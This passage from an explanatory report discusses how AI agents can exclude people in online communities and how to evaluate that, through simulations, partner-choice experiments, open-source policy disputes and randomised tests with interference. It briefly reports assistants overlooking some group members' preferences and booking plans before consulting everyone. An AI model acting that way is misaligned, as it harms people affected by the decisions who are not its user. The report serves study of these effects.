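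Students also felt less valued the more the agent dominated the conversation. As Graffius points out, the researchers did not vary the agent's dominance, so this correlation has more than one possible explanation. If two teammates had little to say to each other, the agent would have had a larger share of the talk whatever it did. Randomly assigning some teams an agent that speaks half as often would show whether its dominance makes students feel less valued.

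The comparison with teams of three students raises another problem, because the agent took a person's place. Students who worked with an agent had only one other person to respond to, instead of two. The researchers used measures per student to reduce this problem, but groups of two and three people may still behave differently. Companies also add agents to existing teams, and to estimate the effect of doing so, the experiment would need teams of two students with no agent.

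Graffius concludes that the study provides evidence about one talkative agent, not about AI teammates in general. That seems right, especially as the model was small, with a fixed personality, and the students had never worked together. But the forum company's agent is also talkative, since it posts in every new thread. The more serious doubt is whether, over time, people get used to a talkative agent or go on feeling left out. Repeated surveys could show which happens. *Out of sync* (2026) describes a five-week study of teams with an AI teammate, which combined chat logs with a survey after each session that included an index of "conversational inequity".

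### Competing with bots to be chosen

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 975 people, on who is left out when people choose a partner. In each round, a person called the selector received 10 points and met two candidates. The selector sent both candidates the same question, read their replies, and either kept the points or invested them in one candidate. An investment tripled to 30 points. The chosen candidate decided how many to give back, and the other candidate got nothing.

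People played in groups of five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five candidates were GPT-4o bots that knew the rules but had no instructions about strategy. The bots were more generous, returning 19.1 points on average in the first experiment, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates in the same groups. They also wrote much longer messages, so a selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one.

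| Bots' identity | Part of the game | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden (first experiment) | All 9 rounds | 41% | 45% |
| Disclosed (second experiment) | First 2 of 10 rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Disclosed (second experiment) | Last 5 of 10 rounds | 54% | 39% |
| Hidden (third experiment) | Last 9 of 18 rounds | 50% | 41% |

In the remaining rounds, selectors kept their points. When the bots' identity was hidden in the first experiment, selectors showed no preference for them, because they credited people with the bots' generosity and blamed bots for people's selfishness. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, covers the first two experiments and reports how this error grew. In the first round, selectors expected human candidates to return 11.8 points, close to the actual 12.9. By the last round,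 they expected 13.7 and got 9.7.

When bots were labelled, selectors avoided them at first, even though they did not expect bots to return less than people. But the labels also let selectors learn about bots and people separately, and in the second half of the game they chose bots more often. An evaluator who tested only the first two rounds would have concluded that disclosure protects people from competition.

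The third experiment repeated both conditions over 18 rounds. With labels, the early bias against bots and their later advantage appeared again. Without labels, bots also overtook people in the second half, which had not happened in the shorter games. Selectors couldn't tell human candidates from bots, and those let down by humans increasingly kept their points. Hiding the bots' identity therefore delayed the human candidates' loss but did not prevent it.

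Jiang and colleagues ran 15 groups in each condition, compared with one in the tangram experiment, and treated the group as the unit of evidence. But only the first experiment included groups without bots, so only it can show how adding bots affects people's chances of being chosen. In that experiment, each human candidate was chosen in 46% of rounds in all-human groups and 44% in mixed ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

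That small difference may understate what would happen in a real market, because the bots replaced five human candidates. On a freelance website, bots would join without replacing anyone. When ten people compete for five selectors' investments, each person wins an investment in about 46% of rounds. If ten bots joined them, each person's chance would fall by half, to about 23%, even if the selectors had no preference between people and bots.

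It is harder to decide whether this loss is unfair. Selectors had a good reason to prefer bots, which returned more points. But everyone was anonymous and met new partners each round, so a generous person could not earn a better reputation than a selfish one. Once selectors learned that people returned less than bots, generous people lost investments because of what other people had done. Individual ratings might prevent this, and an evaluator could test them by adding them to half of the groups.

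GPT-4o is now an old model, but five other models behaved similarly when Jiang and colleagues gave them the same instructions. Changing the bots' goals would probably matter more than using a newer model. Bots that a company built to maximise its own profit might return much less than 19 points, and selectors might then learn to avoid them.

### When agents choose whom to talk to

Agents can also choose whom to form ties with. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) analysed more than 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network whose members are all language models with their own memories. The study examined, among other things, whether repeated interaction leads agents to exclude others. It found homophily, a tendency to form ties with similar members, much as people do.

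Homophily can lead to exclusion if one kind of member is rare. If 95% of members are of one kind and prefer their own, the other 5% will get few replies from most of the network. Members of the small group may still answer each other reliably, so homophily alone doesn't establish exclusion, and the evaluator would have to compare reply rates for each subgroup. Chirper.ai has no human members, so the study can't show whether agents would ignore people in the same way, or which people they would ignore.

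### People affected by someone else's assistant

A person can lose influence over a decision because somebody else's assistant arranged it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built to serve one user but ended up involving other people. Some assistants had several users, such as a family sharing one account. Others wrote to colleagues or negotiated on the user's behalf. People also became involved without any contact, for example because the user's emails mentioned them or a microphone picked up their voices.

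Many of the risks in the review concern privacy, but several concern exclusion:

- Group travel planners left out some members' preferences.
- Scheduling agents committed to plans before they knew when everyone was free.
- Agents that gathered information at work did not always contact everyone who had some of it.
- Assistants in group conversations credited one person's words to another.

The user might rate all of these assistants highly. A trip without the step-free access that one friend needs can still suit the user, and a survey of users would not include the friend. An evaluator should therefore list what each group member asked for and check the final plan against the list.

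Some people who shared an account left out sensitive details, deleted their histories or stopped using the account because others could read what they had written. This counts as exclusion from the account, even though it looks voluntary, because they could no longer use the assistant as freely as they could have with their own account.

Chen, Lu and colleagues identified 118 risks in these studies. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 and only proposed one for 70, while the other 16 had no recorded response. None of the 58 studies demonstrated a reliable way to turn several people's preferences into a plan that was both workable and fair. These counts do not show how common the problems are, because the review included only studies that described a risk and did not collect benefits systematically. For 24 of the risks, the evidence was an argument rather than a result.

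### Bevy, an open-source community in 2026

Bevy is an open-source game engine whose contributors argued about AI for much of 2026. In *Bevy's Sixth Birthday* (Anderson, 2026), the project's founder calls AI "a constant stressor" on the community. The maintainers had banned AI-generated contributions, but according to the *AI Policy* that replaced the ban, reviewers could rarely prove who or what had written a piece of code. Under the ban, an accusation could lead to the rejection of someone's work and to "formal and informal exclusion from the community". Contributors who admitted to using AI risked punishment that those who kept quiet usually avoided.

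The new policy allows careful use of AI for code if contributors disclose it and understand every line. It still bans AI-written prose and messages. It also gives members the right to refuse to review AI-assisted work, so that people who reject AI can remain part of the project. If many reviewers used that right, contributors who disclosed their use of AI might wait longer for a review and again have a reason to hide it. The project could check for this by comparing waiting times for disclosed AI-assisted work with those for other work.

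Some community members who reject AI say they are the ones losing their place. In *It Breaks a Village*, a contributor who writes as fallible (2026) reports that they almost stopped work on a redesign of Bevy's plugin system for five weeks. According to fallible, members feel worse about posting their projects in the showcase channel because so many posts there now involve AI. The contributor has opened a separate space for people who want to avoid AI.

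The maintainers' statements confirm part of this. Anderson agrees that people are tired and upset, and that the ban encouraged "toxic witch hunts". But fallible thinks the claim that the ban was unenforceable is a pretext, and compares rejecting a pull request to turning down a leaflet. The two sides disagree about who was at risk of exclusion. Those who wrote the policy worried about people wrongly suspected of using AI, while fallible worried about people who had valued a community without it, and both groups could have lost something.

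The published totals don't show whether contributors left or stopped getting replies. Anderson reports that the number of people who had ever contributed rose from 1,291 to 1,527 in a year, and the number of showcase posts from 5,697 to 6,906. Both are running totals, which can rise even if most of the earlier contributors have left. A better test would be the share of last year's contributors who contributed again, or the share of showcase posts that got a reply from another person.

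Even with those numbers, Bevy's history could not show that AI caused anyone to leave. Similar projects make poor controls because they were exposed to AI too. A Godot maintainer quoted in PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* called such submissions draining and demoralising. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython conference that kept returning to the loss of human connection. People who attend such a discussion or write a long post about a conflict may be more upset than those who don't.

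Other maintainers have seen participation widen. de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, now involve AI. AI-written fixes were often wrong at first, but over the past year they have come much closer to what the project needs. Users who once could only report a bug can now send a usable fix.

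At Bevy, the AI tools, the ban, the accusations and the debate about a new policy overlapped, and each could have driven people away. The project also introduced a new system for setting priorities in the same year, and Anderson says that its rollout made members anxious. The new policy's adoption can't explain why fallible's work first stalled, although the debate that led to it might. The work stalled in early August, five weeks before fallible's post of 9 September, and Anderson wrote on 10 August that the policy had not yet been released.

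## Agent-based simulation: how it works and when its results can be trusted

Researchers can rerun a simulated community as often as they like, with and without an AI agent, whereas nobody can rerun Bevy's year without the AI tools or without the ban. Simulation also leaves no real newcomer unanswered. It is much harder to find out whether real people would react as the simulated ones do.

An agent-based simulation is a program in which many individuals act and respond to each other, and group patterns emerge from their actions. Modellers call each individual an agent, even if it represents a person. On a simulated forum, it is clearer to call the people "members" and keep "agent" for the AI system under test.

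### A simulated gardening forum

The company with the forum agent could run its simulation in six steps:

1. Build a population of, say, 500 members with different knowledge, habits and patience. One of them is a retired grower who looks for questions about blight every morning.
2. Give the members memories of what happened to them on the forum, and ties to the members whose posts they read.
3. Set the order in which members and the agent act.
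4. Run the forum for six simulated months without the agent, then run it again from the same starting point with the agent.
5. Repeat both runs with new random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its chance events, such as who logs in on a wet Tuesday.
6. Compare an outcome chosen in advance, such as the share of newcomers who post again. The average difference between the two sets of runs is the simulation's estimate of the total effect.

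Each step involves choices that can change the result. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, describe a detailed version of the first two steps, built to test the policies of social platforms. Their program reads a real user's posts and infers a likely social role, interests, a writing style and habits of interaction. Simulated users can follow and unfollow each other, so their ties change from round to round. Their memories fade, and the chance that a user recalls a particular memory is proportional to

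e^(−λΔt) × (similarity between the memory and the current post),

where Δt is the age of the memory and λ sets how fast it fades. If λ is 0.1 per round, a memory from seven rounds ago is about half as likely to come up as an equally relevant new one. On the forum, λ would help determine how long the grower remembers that nobody read the last ten answers.

The order of actions matters too. Suppose each round represents a day and members act before the agent. The simulated grower will then find many unanswered questions, although the real agent would have answered most of them within thirty seconds. Because of this scheduling rule, the simulation would miss the grower's departure.

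A simulated election illustrates why the fifth step is necessary. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) created a fictional town whose residents used a working copy of the social network Mastodon. In one version, they made one voter a partisan who spread disinformation for one of two candidates for mayor. With 20 residents, the other candidate's early lead soon shrank to almost nothing, but with 100, the vote went much as it did without the partisan. The researchers suggest that a larger population dilutes one manipulator's influence. That is plausible, but they ran each version once, and the results fluctuated more in the smaller town, so the difference could also be due to chance.

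### Members that follow rules and members played by language models

The crowds in Granovetter's riot example are rule-based, since each person acts at a fixed threshold. A rule for the forum's grower might be "answer any open question about tomatoes, and stop visiting after twenty visits without finding one". Anyone can read such a rule, change the twenty to ten, and run the program thousands of times with little computing power. But the modeller may have invented the rule. A grower who only counts open questions also can't react to what the agent writes, so a curt agent and a kind one would have the same effect.

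In a generative simulation, language models play the members. The model that plays the grower receives a profile, some memories and the current threads, and generates the grower's actions and posts. The company can therefore put its real agent into the simulated forum, where the members read its replies.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes the drawbacks of this realism. Nobody can look up why a model made the grower leave, and the same input may produce a different decision next time. Models tend to exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a social group. They may also repeat events from their training data when the modeller wants to see whether the agents' interactions would produce those events.

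Generative simulations are also slow. Simulating one day in the town with 20 residents took nearly two and a half hours and cost $10, even with a cheap model. Prices have changed since 2024, but simulating a forum requires hundreds of members, months of simulated time and many repeated runs.

### Accuracy for a purpose

Modellers aim for operational validity, which means that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, in the situations where they intend to use it. Simulations don't reproduce whole communities, and they don't have to. If the company wants to know how the agent will change the share of newcomers who return, the simulation must get that change roughly right, but it can be wrong about which varieties of tomato the members grow.

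Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 generative simulations and sorted the researchers' validation methods into five kinds. The examples in the table apply each kind to the forum.

| Kind of validation | Example on the simulated forum |
|---|---|
| Judgement by people or by a language model | Graders can't tell simulated threads from real ones |
| Comparison with well-known social patterns | A few members write most of the posts |
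| Comparison with similar models | An earlier simulation of a forum gave the same result |
| Comparison with data from people | The share of newcomers who return matches the forum's records |
| Internal consistency | The result stays the same when the profiles are reworded slightly |

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied only on subjective validation, such as asking judges whether the behaviour looked human or arguing that it resembled a known pattern. Another seven used more objective methods, but only as supporting evidence. Some researchers used a language model to judge whether language models were realistic. Most studies based their conclusions on a single run, and none thoroughly tested how much the results depended on the simulation's settings.

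The search for studies ended in March 2025, and some later simulations have been more careful. But running a simulation several times doesn't make up for comparing it with the wrong data. Larooij and Törnberg point out that researchers usually build social media simulations to test the effects of algorithms, but often validate them by checking whether the posts read like real ones. That check is irrelevant unless the algorithm responds to style. Researchers would need to know whether simulated users react to each other and to the platform at the same times and in the same ways as real users.

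### How two realistic forums can give opposite forecasts

Suppose the company builds two simulated forums. In both, members write convincing posts and answer half of the newcomers' questions. In forum A, a newcomer has a 50% chance of returning if another member answered, and a 10% chance otherwise. In forum B, the chance is 50% if anyone answered, including an agent, and 10% if no one did.

Without the agent, 30% of newcomers return in both forums (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%), which matches the real forum's records. The company then adds the agent, which answers every question immediately, and the share of questions that members answer falls to 20%.

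| | Newcomers who return without the agent | Newcomers who return with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A: only a member's answer brings newcomers back | 30% | 18% |
| Forum B: any answer brings newcomers back | 30% | 50% |

A judge reading the threads would find both forums equally believable, and both pass the comparison with data from people. The old records can't show which forum is right, because members wrote every answer in them. Only evidence about how newcomers respond to an agent's answers could show that.

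*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes the underlying mistake as a confusion of two levels, in which researchers show that a single simulated person behaves convincingly and then treat this as evidence that the whole simulation can explore situations nobody has seen. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends changing the supposed cause inside the simulation, measuring what happens, and then checking whether the effect holds with other models and other wordings. In the polarisation experiment by Piao and colleagues, for example, replacing self-chosen partners with random ones removed the lasting split into two camps. Such a test can establish what causes an effect in the simulation, but it can't show that the effect has the same cause in people.

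Even a single simulated comment can sound like a person without responding like one. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, had small language models predict real users' next replies in English, German and Luxembourgish. After extra training on real comments, the models' Luxembourgish replies were closer to the users' actual replies in length but further from them in meaning. The models also did better when given a user's past replies than when given a written biography. A company that simulates its own forum should therefore prefer members' posting histories to descriptions such as "a patient retired grower".

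### Six changes to a simulated platform

The reviewers also built their own simulation, described in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), in which 500 simulated users with profiles drawn from a US election survey could post about the news, repost, and follow each other. Each user's timeline had five posts from accounts they followed and five from other accounts, favoring posts that already had many reposts. GPT-4o-mini controlled all the users, and each version ran five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

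Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follow ties stayed within a political camp. The most popular 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes that others had proposed as remedies.

| Change to the platform | Main results |
|---|---|
| Show posts from other accounts in order of time | Attention spread much more evenly, but extreme users gained relative influence |
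| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
| Favour posts from political opponents | Little effect |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Slightly more ties between camps and less advantage for partisans, but somewhat less equal attention |
| Hide repost and follower counts | More following and reposting, but little change in the network |
| Hide biographies | Little effect |

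They conclude that the problems may come from the basic design of social media, in which emotional reposts determine who gains followers. Half of each timeline in the basic version consisted of popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which is a simple recommendation algorithm, although their discussion describes the three problems as arising without one. When their first change removed this algorithm, the most-followed user's average fell from 203 followers to 56, so the algorithm caused much of the inequality. The division into camps hardly changed, which supports their conclusion on that point.

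A single run of each version could have been misleading. The E–I index measures division between camps as the share of ties that cross between groups minus the share within them. It averaged −0.84 in the basic version and −0.74 when the platform favoured empathy and reasoning, but one of the five basic runs also scored −0.74. A researcher who compared that run with a typical run of the changed version would have found no effect.

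If results varied as much between runs of the changed version as between the basic runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.036. The improvement of 0.10 is then about 2.8 standard errors. That would be good evidence if this were a single planned comparison, but it is weaker because this was the best result among six changes.

Larooij and Törnberg made each change more extreme than a real platform would, and treat the results as upper limits on what that change could achieve. This holds only if real users respond no more strongly than simulated ones. Simulated users might respond too little to an opponent's post, for instance, which would lead a platform to reject a remedy that works. Larooij and Törnberg validated the simulation mainly by showing that its basic version reproduced well-known patterns, which doesn't test how users respond to a change. They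 fairly describe their findings as a starting point for further research.

### Users who never met each other

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) compared their simulation with the measured effect of a change on real people. They wanted to know how a platform could get users to engage more with reliable news. GPT-4o-mini played 13,835 users with different ages, genders and education levels. In each of 20 steps, a user saw 40 real posts from Twitter (now X) and could like, comment, repost or follow.

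One group of users saw an unchanged feed of 40 posts. In the other groups, news posts replaced two or four of those posts. The researchers also put two news posts at the top of the feed for one group, and showed them under a celebrity's name for another.

| Feed | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions | Compared with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 | 1.1% | |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% | Yes |
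| Two added, under a celebrity's name | 0.347 | 15.0% | No |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% | Yes |
| Two added, near the top | 1.618 | 40.8% | No |

Moving news up the feed had by far the largest effect, producing about sixty times the activity on an unchanged feed, but no comparable human study existed for that change. Li and colleagues also explain why the effect may be too large. On the unchanged feed, 70% of all actions went to the first three posts, and the top post got as much engagement whether or not it was news. People scroll through a feed, while a language model receives all 40 posts as one long text. Models are known to favour certain positions in long texts, so the simulation may have measured how GPT-4o-mini reads such a text.

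Li and colleagues compared their results for added posts with a 2024 YouTube experiment by Yu and colleagues. In that experiment, the share of news rose by about 12 percentage points in recommendations and by 16.3 points in what people watched, so the rise in viewing was 1.36 times the rise in recommendations. The simulated ratios were 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four, which Li and colleagues present as close agreement.

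The agreement shows that the simulated effect goes in the right direction, but it hardly tests whether the model chooses news for the reasons people do. A user who picked posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because ten more points of news in the feed would lead to ten more points of news among the user's actions. The condition with four added posts came closest to the YouTube experiment in how much news it added, yet its ratio is closer to 1 than to the human ratio.

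A more basic limit for studying group-level effects is that the simulated users could not influence each other. They couldn't write new posts, and every feed came from a pool of posts the researchers had fixed beforehand. If one user reposted an article, nobody else was more likely to see it. The study therefore simulated 13,835 separate people rather than a community, so the total effect had to equal the sum of the individual effects.

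This design is reasonable for studying individual attention, but the forum company would need to let its simulated members read and answer each other. Even with interacting users, most existing simulations do not adequately represent how an intervention and a group's response keep changing each other, according to *IntervenSim* (2026). For example, the company might make the agent post less after members complain, and members might then return.

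### A simulated discussion and a real one

Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) ran the most direct test for a forum agent in *AI-human hybrid conversations*. They used AI agents to simulate online discussions, then put similar agents into real discussions with people.

The simulation started from 120 Reddit threads about technology, games, entertainment and relationships. GPT-5.2 added 15 comments to each thread, one at a time, so each could respond to the earlier ones. The model had no assigned identity in one version and played one of 68 personas in another. Each persona combined an age group and a gender with a writing style taken from real Reddit users.

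Chakraborty and colleagues measured how similar the comments in a thread were by averaging the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so a lower score means more varied comments. Human comments scored 0.225, those by agents with personas 0.458, and those by agents without personas 0.541. Personas brought the agents' average comment length to 36 words, close to the human average of 34. An evaluator who checked only length would have judged the agents with personas realistic, even though their comments were much more alike than people's.

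In November 2026, the researchers invited 221 students to discuss Thanksgiving memories on a forum over four days. Of the nine threads, three had only people, three included agents without personas, and three included agents with personas. In the threads with agents, an agent had a chance to reply after every two human comments. All students knew that AI might take part, but the agents' comments were not labeled as AI.

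| | People only | With agents without personas | With agents with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the students' own comments | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Students who received no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |

The students' own comments became more varied when agents were in the thread, even though the simulated agents wrote comments that were too similar, which might have led an evaluator to predict a narrower discussion. The students brought up films, games and other holidays more often than they did in threads with only people, where they wrote more about common themes such as football and dinners with friends.

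The two results are compatible because the simulation produced comments by agents, while the experiment measured what people write when agents are present. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation never observes people responding to an intervention. The forum company mainly wants to know how people will respond. The two studies also used different topics, so a better test would be to simulate the Thanksgiving discussion with the students as members and publish the forecast before inviting real students.

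Fewer students went unanswered partly because replies from agents count as replies. Students replied to each other about as often as before when the agents had personas, and less often when the agents had none. Quick replies seem to have kept fewer people in the discussion than Chakraborty and colleagues suggest. Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and only agents replied that fast. But the share of students who posted a second time was almost the same in all three conditions. Perhaps the students who got quick replies would have stayed anyway.

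Nine threads can prove very little, because each thread counts as one observation, however many students are in it. Consider a comparison of three threads with people only and three with one kind of agent. There are 20 ways to divide the six threads between the two groups, and in two of them every thread in one group is more varied than every thread in the other. So even if all three threads with agents were more varied than all three without, a complete separation in one direction or the other would occur by chance one time in ten.

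Combining both kinds of agent gives three threads against six, and there are 84 ways to divide nine threads into groups of those sizes. A perfect separation in the predicted direction would then occur by chance only once in 84 times, but the test would no longer distinguish between the two kinds of agent. The published averages don't show whether the separation was perfect. The topic was also friendly and gave the students little reason to argue, so the result might not carry over to a dispute about weedkiller.

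### When the agent and its public make the same mistakes

Simulations will probably improve as language models improve. A better model can keep track of a longer history on the forum and play a profile more consistently. Cheaper models also make hundreds of repetitions affordable. Some evidence suggests that models already predict people's reactions fairly well. Li and colleagues cite a test in which simulated people reproduced 76% of experimental findings in marketing research.

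That record mostly concerns individuals who respond to a fixed message, and small errors can add up when members of a group respond to each other for months. A more capable model also doesn't necessarily behave more like a person. Developers train models to be accurate, polite and helpful, while a forum includes people who are wrong, tired or rude. GPT-5 was an exception among the models Hitz and colleagues tested, so changing the model can change how an idea spreads through a simulated group.

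A more serious problem arises when the agent under test and the simulated members run on the same model, or on models with similar training. If the model rates a certain style of reply as friendly, the agent will write in that style and the simulated members will respond well to it. Real members might find it patronising. The agent would then pass the test because the simulated members share its error.

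Simulations of both discussions and elections show signs of such errors. The comments that Chakraborty and colleagues simulated were more positive and much less toxic than human ones, even when the model first read 25 human comments. Those threads would make online discussion seem calmer than it is, and a tester might credit an agent with preventing arguments that the simulated users would not have had anyway. In the simulated town, voters at first preferred the more left-leaning candidate, which Puelma Touzel and colleagues think may reflect the model's political lean. A test with such voters could make an agent that shares their lean look neutral.

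Running a simulation more times does not remove an error that every run shares. Suppose the agent would reduce the share of newcomers who return by 6 points, but the simulated newcomers like its style so much that the forecast is 8 points too high. The simulation will predict a gain of 2 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, a hundred runs with the agent and a hundred without give a standard error of 0.7 points, so the company would have a precise, statistically significant result in the wrong direction.

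The company could have models from several developers play the members, but this solves only part of the problem. Chakraborty and colleagues also examined 485 threads from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents built on various models write all the posts. Comments there were more varied than in their simulation, with a similarity of 0.321 compared with 0.458. But they were also more positive and less toxic, so their tone was even further from that of people. The comparison is rough because the threads covered different posts, but it suggests that many current models share the same bias towards pleasant conversation.

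Two other checks could expose a shared error. The company could simulate a past change whose result it knows, such as a new rule for beginners' questions, and see whether the simulation predicts what happened. It could also add a deliberately harmful agent to the simulation, for example one that mocks newcomers. If the simulated newcomers keep coming back, the simulation can't detect that kind of harm, and a good result for the real agent would be weak evidence that it is harmless.

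### What a simulated forum is good for

A simulation with these weaknesses can still help the company choose between designs. In the two simulated forums above, the agent answered every question at once. Suppose it waits a day instead, so that members answer half of the questions as before and the agent answers the rest. In forum A, 30% of newcomers would return, up from 18% with instant replies. In forum B, 50% would return either way. The delay is better in one forum and no worse in the other, so the company could reject instant replies without knowing which forum is more realistic.

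This conclusion also assumes that newcomers don't mind waiting a day. In the Thanksgiving experiment, when a reply took more than five minutes, the student had usually left already. If newcomers on the gardening forum are as impatient, the delay could reduce returns in forum B. The company should therefore rerun the simulation with different levels of patience, and rule out a design only if it does badly under every assumption that seems plausible. Finding no harm is much weaker evidence, because the simulation may lack the process that would cause the harm.

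A simulation can also show which processes could produce an effect. The company could keep the agent in the simulated forum but make members ignore its speed, so that they answer as many questions as before. If the forum no longer loses newcomers, then in that simulation the agent causes the loss by discouraging members from answering. If the loss remains, the cause must be something else, such as the agent's tone. Simulation is well suited to studying Leibo's changes of equilibrium, which build on themselves, because a program can cover a simulated year in days and start from many different situations.

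The results also help the company decide what to record. Forums A and B give opposite forecasts only because newcomers respond differently to an answer from an agent. If a trial counted returning newcomers but not who had answered them, the company could not tell why the number changed. For each newcomer's question, the company should record whether a member or the agent answered first and how long the newcomer waited. It should start recording before the agent arrives, so that it knows how long newcomers were willing to wait for a member.

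## Why ordinary randomised tests can miss a group effect

The company's simulations can't show how real members will respond, so it eventually has to try the agent on people. Most companies would use an A/B test, which gives a new product to a random half of users and compares them with the other half. Social media platforms routinely run large experiments, although Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that the platforms usually don't disclose them. An A/B test of the forum agent could find no effect even if the agent had made every member in both halves less civil.

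### What an A/B test assumes

An A/B test works well when users don't affect each other. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that tries a new colour scheme on some of its users. The colours on one person's screen don't affect anyone else, so the people who see the new scheme behave as they would if everybody had it, and the rest behave as they would if nobody did.

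When an A/B test gives an agent to half of a forum's members, the other half still read the agent's posts. Because of this interference, neither half behaves as it would if everybody or nobody had the agent. The test compares members who have the agent with members who don't, on a forum where the agent is already present.

A live test has an advantage over scoring answers because users can react to the agent, but their reactions can also make a better model look worse. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example in which two models both write a usable email for 90% of first requests. The better model writes more excellent emails, so its users trust it with harder tasks. Its success rate over two requests is then 81%, against 87% for the weaker model. An A/B test would rank the weaker model higher, although the better one does at least as well on every kind of task. Li's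 analysis covers how each user adapts to a model, but assumes that users don't affect each other.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

Suppose an evaluator scores each forum member's civility from 0 to 100. Let Yᵢ(z, s) be the score member i would have, where z is 1 if that member has the agent and 0 if not, and s is the share of the forum's members who have it. Statisticians call these scores potential outcomes because only one of them happens for each member. Y(z, s) is the average of Yᵢ(z, s) over all members.

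In 2008 the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran defined several effects for situations with interference. VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran (2014), in *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis*, restate them, and in the forum's notation three of them are:

- **Direct effect:** Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), the difference that having the agent makes when a share s of the forum has it.
- **Spillover effect:** Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0), the difference that other people's use makes to members without the agent.
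- **Total effect:** Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0), the difference between having the agent on such a forum and being on a forum without it.

The total effect is the sum of the other two, because Y(0, s) cancels out.

Suppose half of one forum's members get the agent, and everyone reads its posts. The average civility score is 60 both for members who have the agent and for those who don't. In comparable forums without the agent, the average is 70. The direct effect is 60 − 60 = 0, the spillover effect is 60 − 70 = −10, and the total effect is −10. An A/B test on the first forum estimates only the direct effect, so it would show no difference.

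The −10 applies to a forum where half of the members have the agent. The company needs to know the total effect of full deployment, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). That would also be −10 if the agent's presence alone causes the damage, but about −20 if the damage is proportional to the number of members who have it.

An A/B test can even get the sign of the effect wrong. If members with the agent scored 62 and those without it scored 55, the test would show a gain of 7 points, even though both groups scored below the 70 found in forums without the agent. VanderWeele and colleagues describe how the sociologist Sobel found this problem in studies of housing vouchers, which helped families leave poor neighbourhoods. The usual comparison takes the effect on families who received vouchers and subtracts the effect on families who stayed behind, who may have lost support when their neighbours left. The difference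 could be positive even if both effects were harmful.

The direct effect can also change with the share of people treated. VanderWeele and colleagues describe a hypothetical cholera vaccine trial, based on real data, with five communities. The vaccine's direct effect was 3.64 fewer cases per 1,000 people a year where 30% of people were vaccinated, but only 1.30 where 50% were. Unvaccinated people had 2.81 fewer cases per 1,000 in the communities with more vaccination, which narrowed the difference between them and vaccinated people. With so few communities, the standard error of that spillover estimate is about 1.75, so it could still be due to chance.

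### What the notation leaves out

Writing outcomes as Yᵢ(z, s) means assuming that only the share of members with the agent matters, not which members have it. Without an assumption like this, there would be too many possibilities to study. Even in a forum of 20 members, there are over a million ways to choose who has the agent, and each member could respond differently to every one.

*Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) uses the term exposure mapping for a rule that sorts all these possibilities into a manageable number of exposures. An effect is then the difference between average outcomes under two exposures. The paper applies this to a school programme against conflict, in which students could take part or hear about it from friends who did. The estimates depend on choosing a good rule. On the gardening forum, a rule based only on the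 share of people given the agent would miss the difference between giving it to the retired grower, whom everyone reads, and giving it to someone who never posts.

An evaluator also has to decide whose outcomes to average. Suppose people on a forum score 70 on average before any agents join. Agents then take over 20% of the accounts and score 90, while the people's average falls to 60. The average over all accounts is now 66, so a loss of 10 points among people looks like a loss of 4. On some platforms, nobody knows for certain which accounts belong to people. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) gives a way to estimate the total effect on people from each account's probability of being human. The method compares large sets of accounts that differ in their likely share of humans and in how much treatment they received.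 It recovered the right answer on a simulated platform, but language models played both the people and the agents.

### Randomising whole forums

Cluster randomisation gives the agent to everyone on some forums and to nobody on others, so it directly estimates the total effect of full deployment. In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) say that wanting to measure total effects is a good reason to choose this design, but they advise randomising individuals wherever that would answer the question.

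The design assumes that forums don't affect each other. If some people post on both a treated forum and a control forum, they may bring the less civil tone of the first to the second. The control forum then becomes less civil too, so the test underestimates the harm. Using larger units, such as all the gardening forums in a country, would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to randomise.

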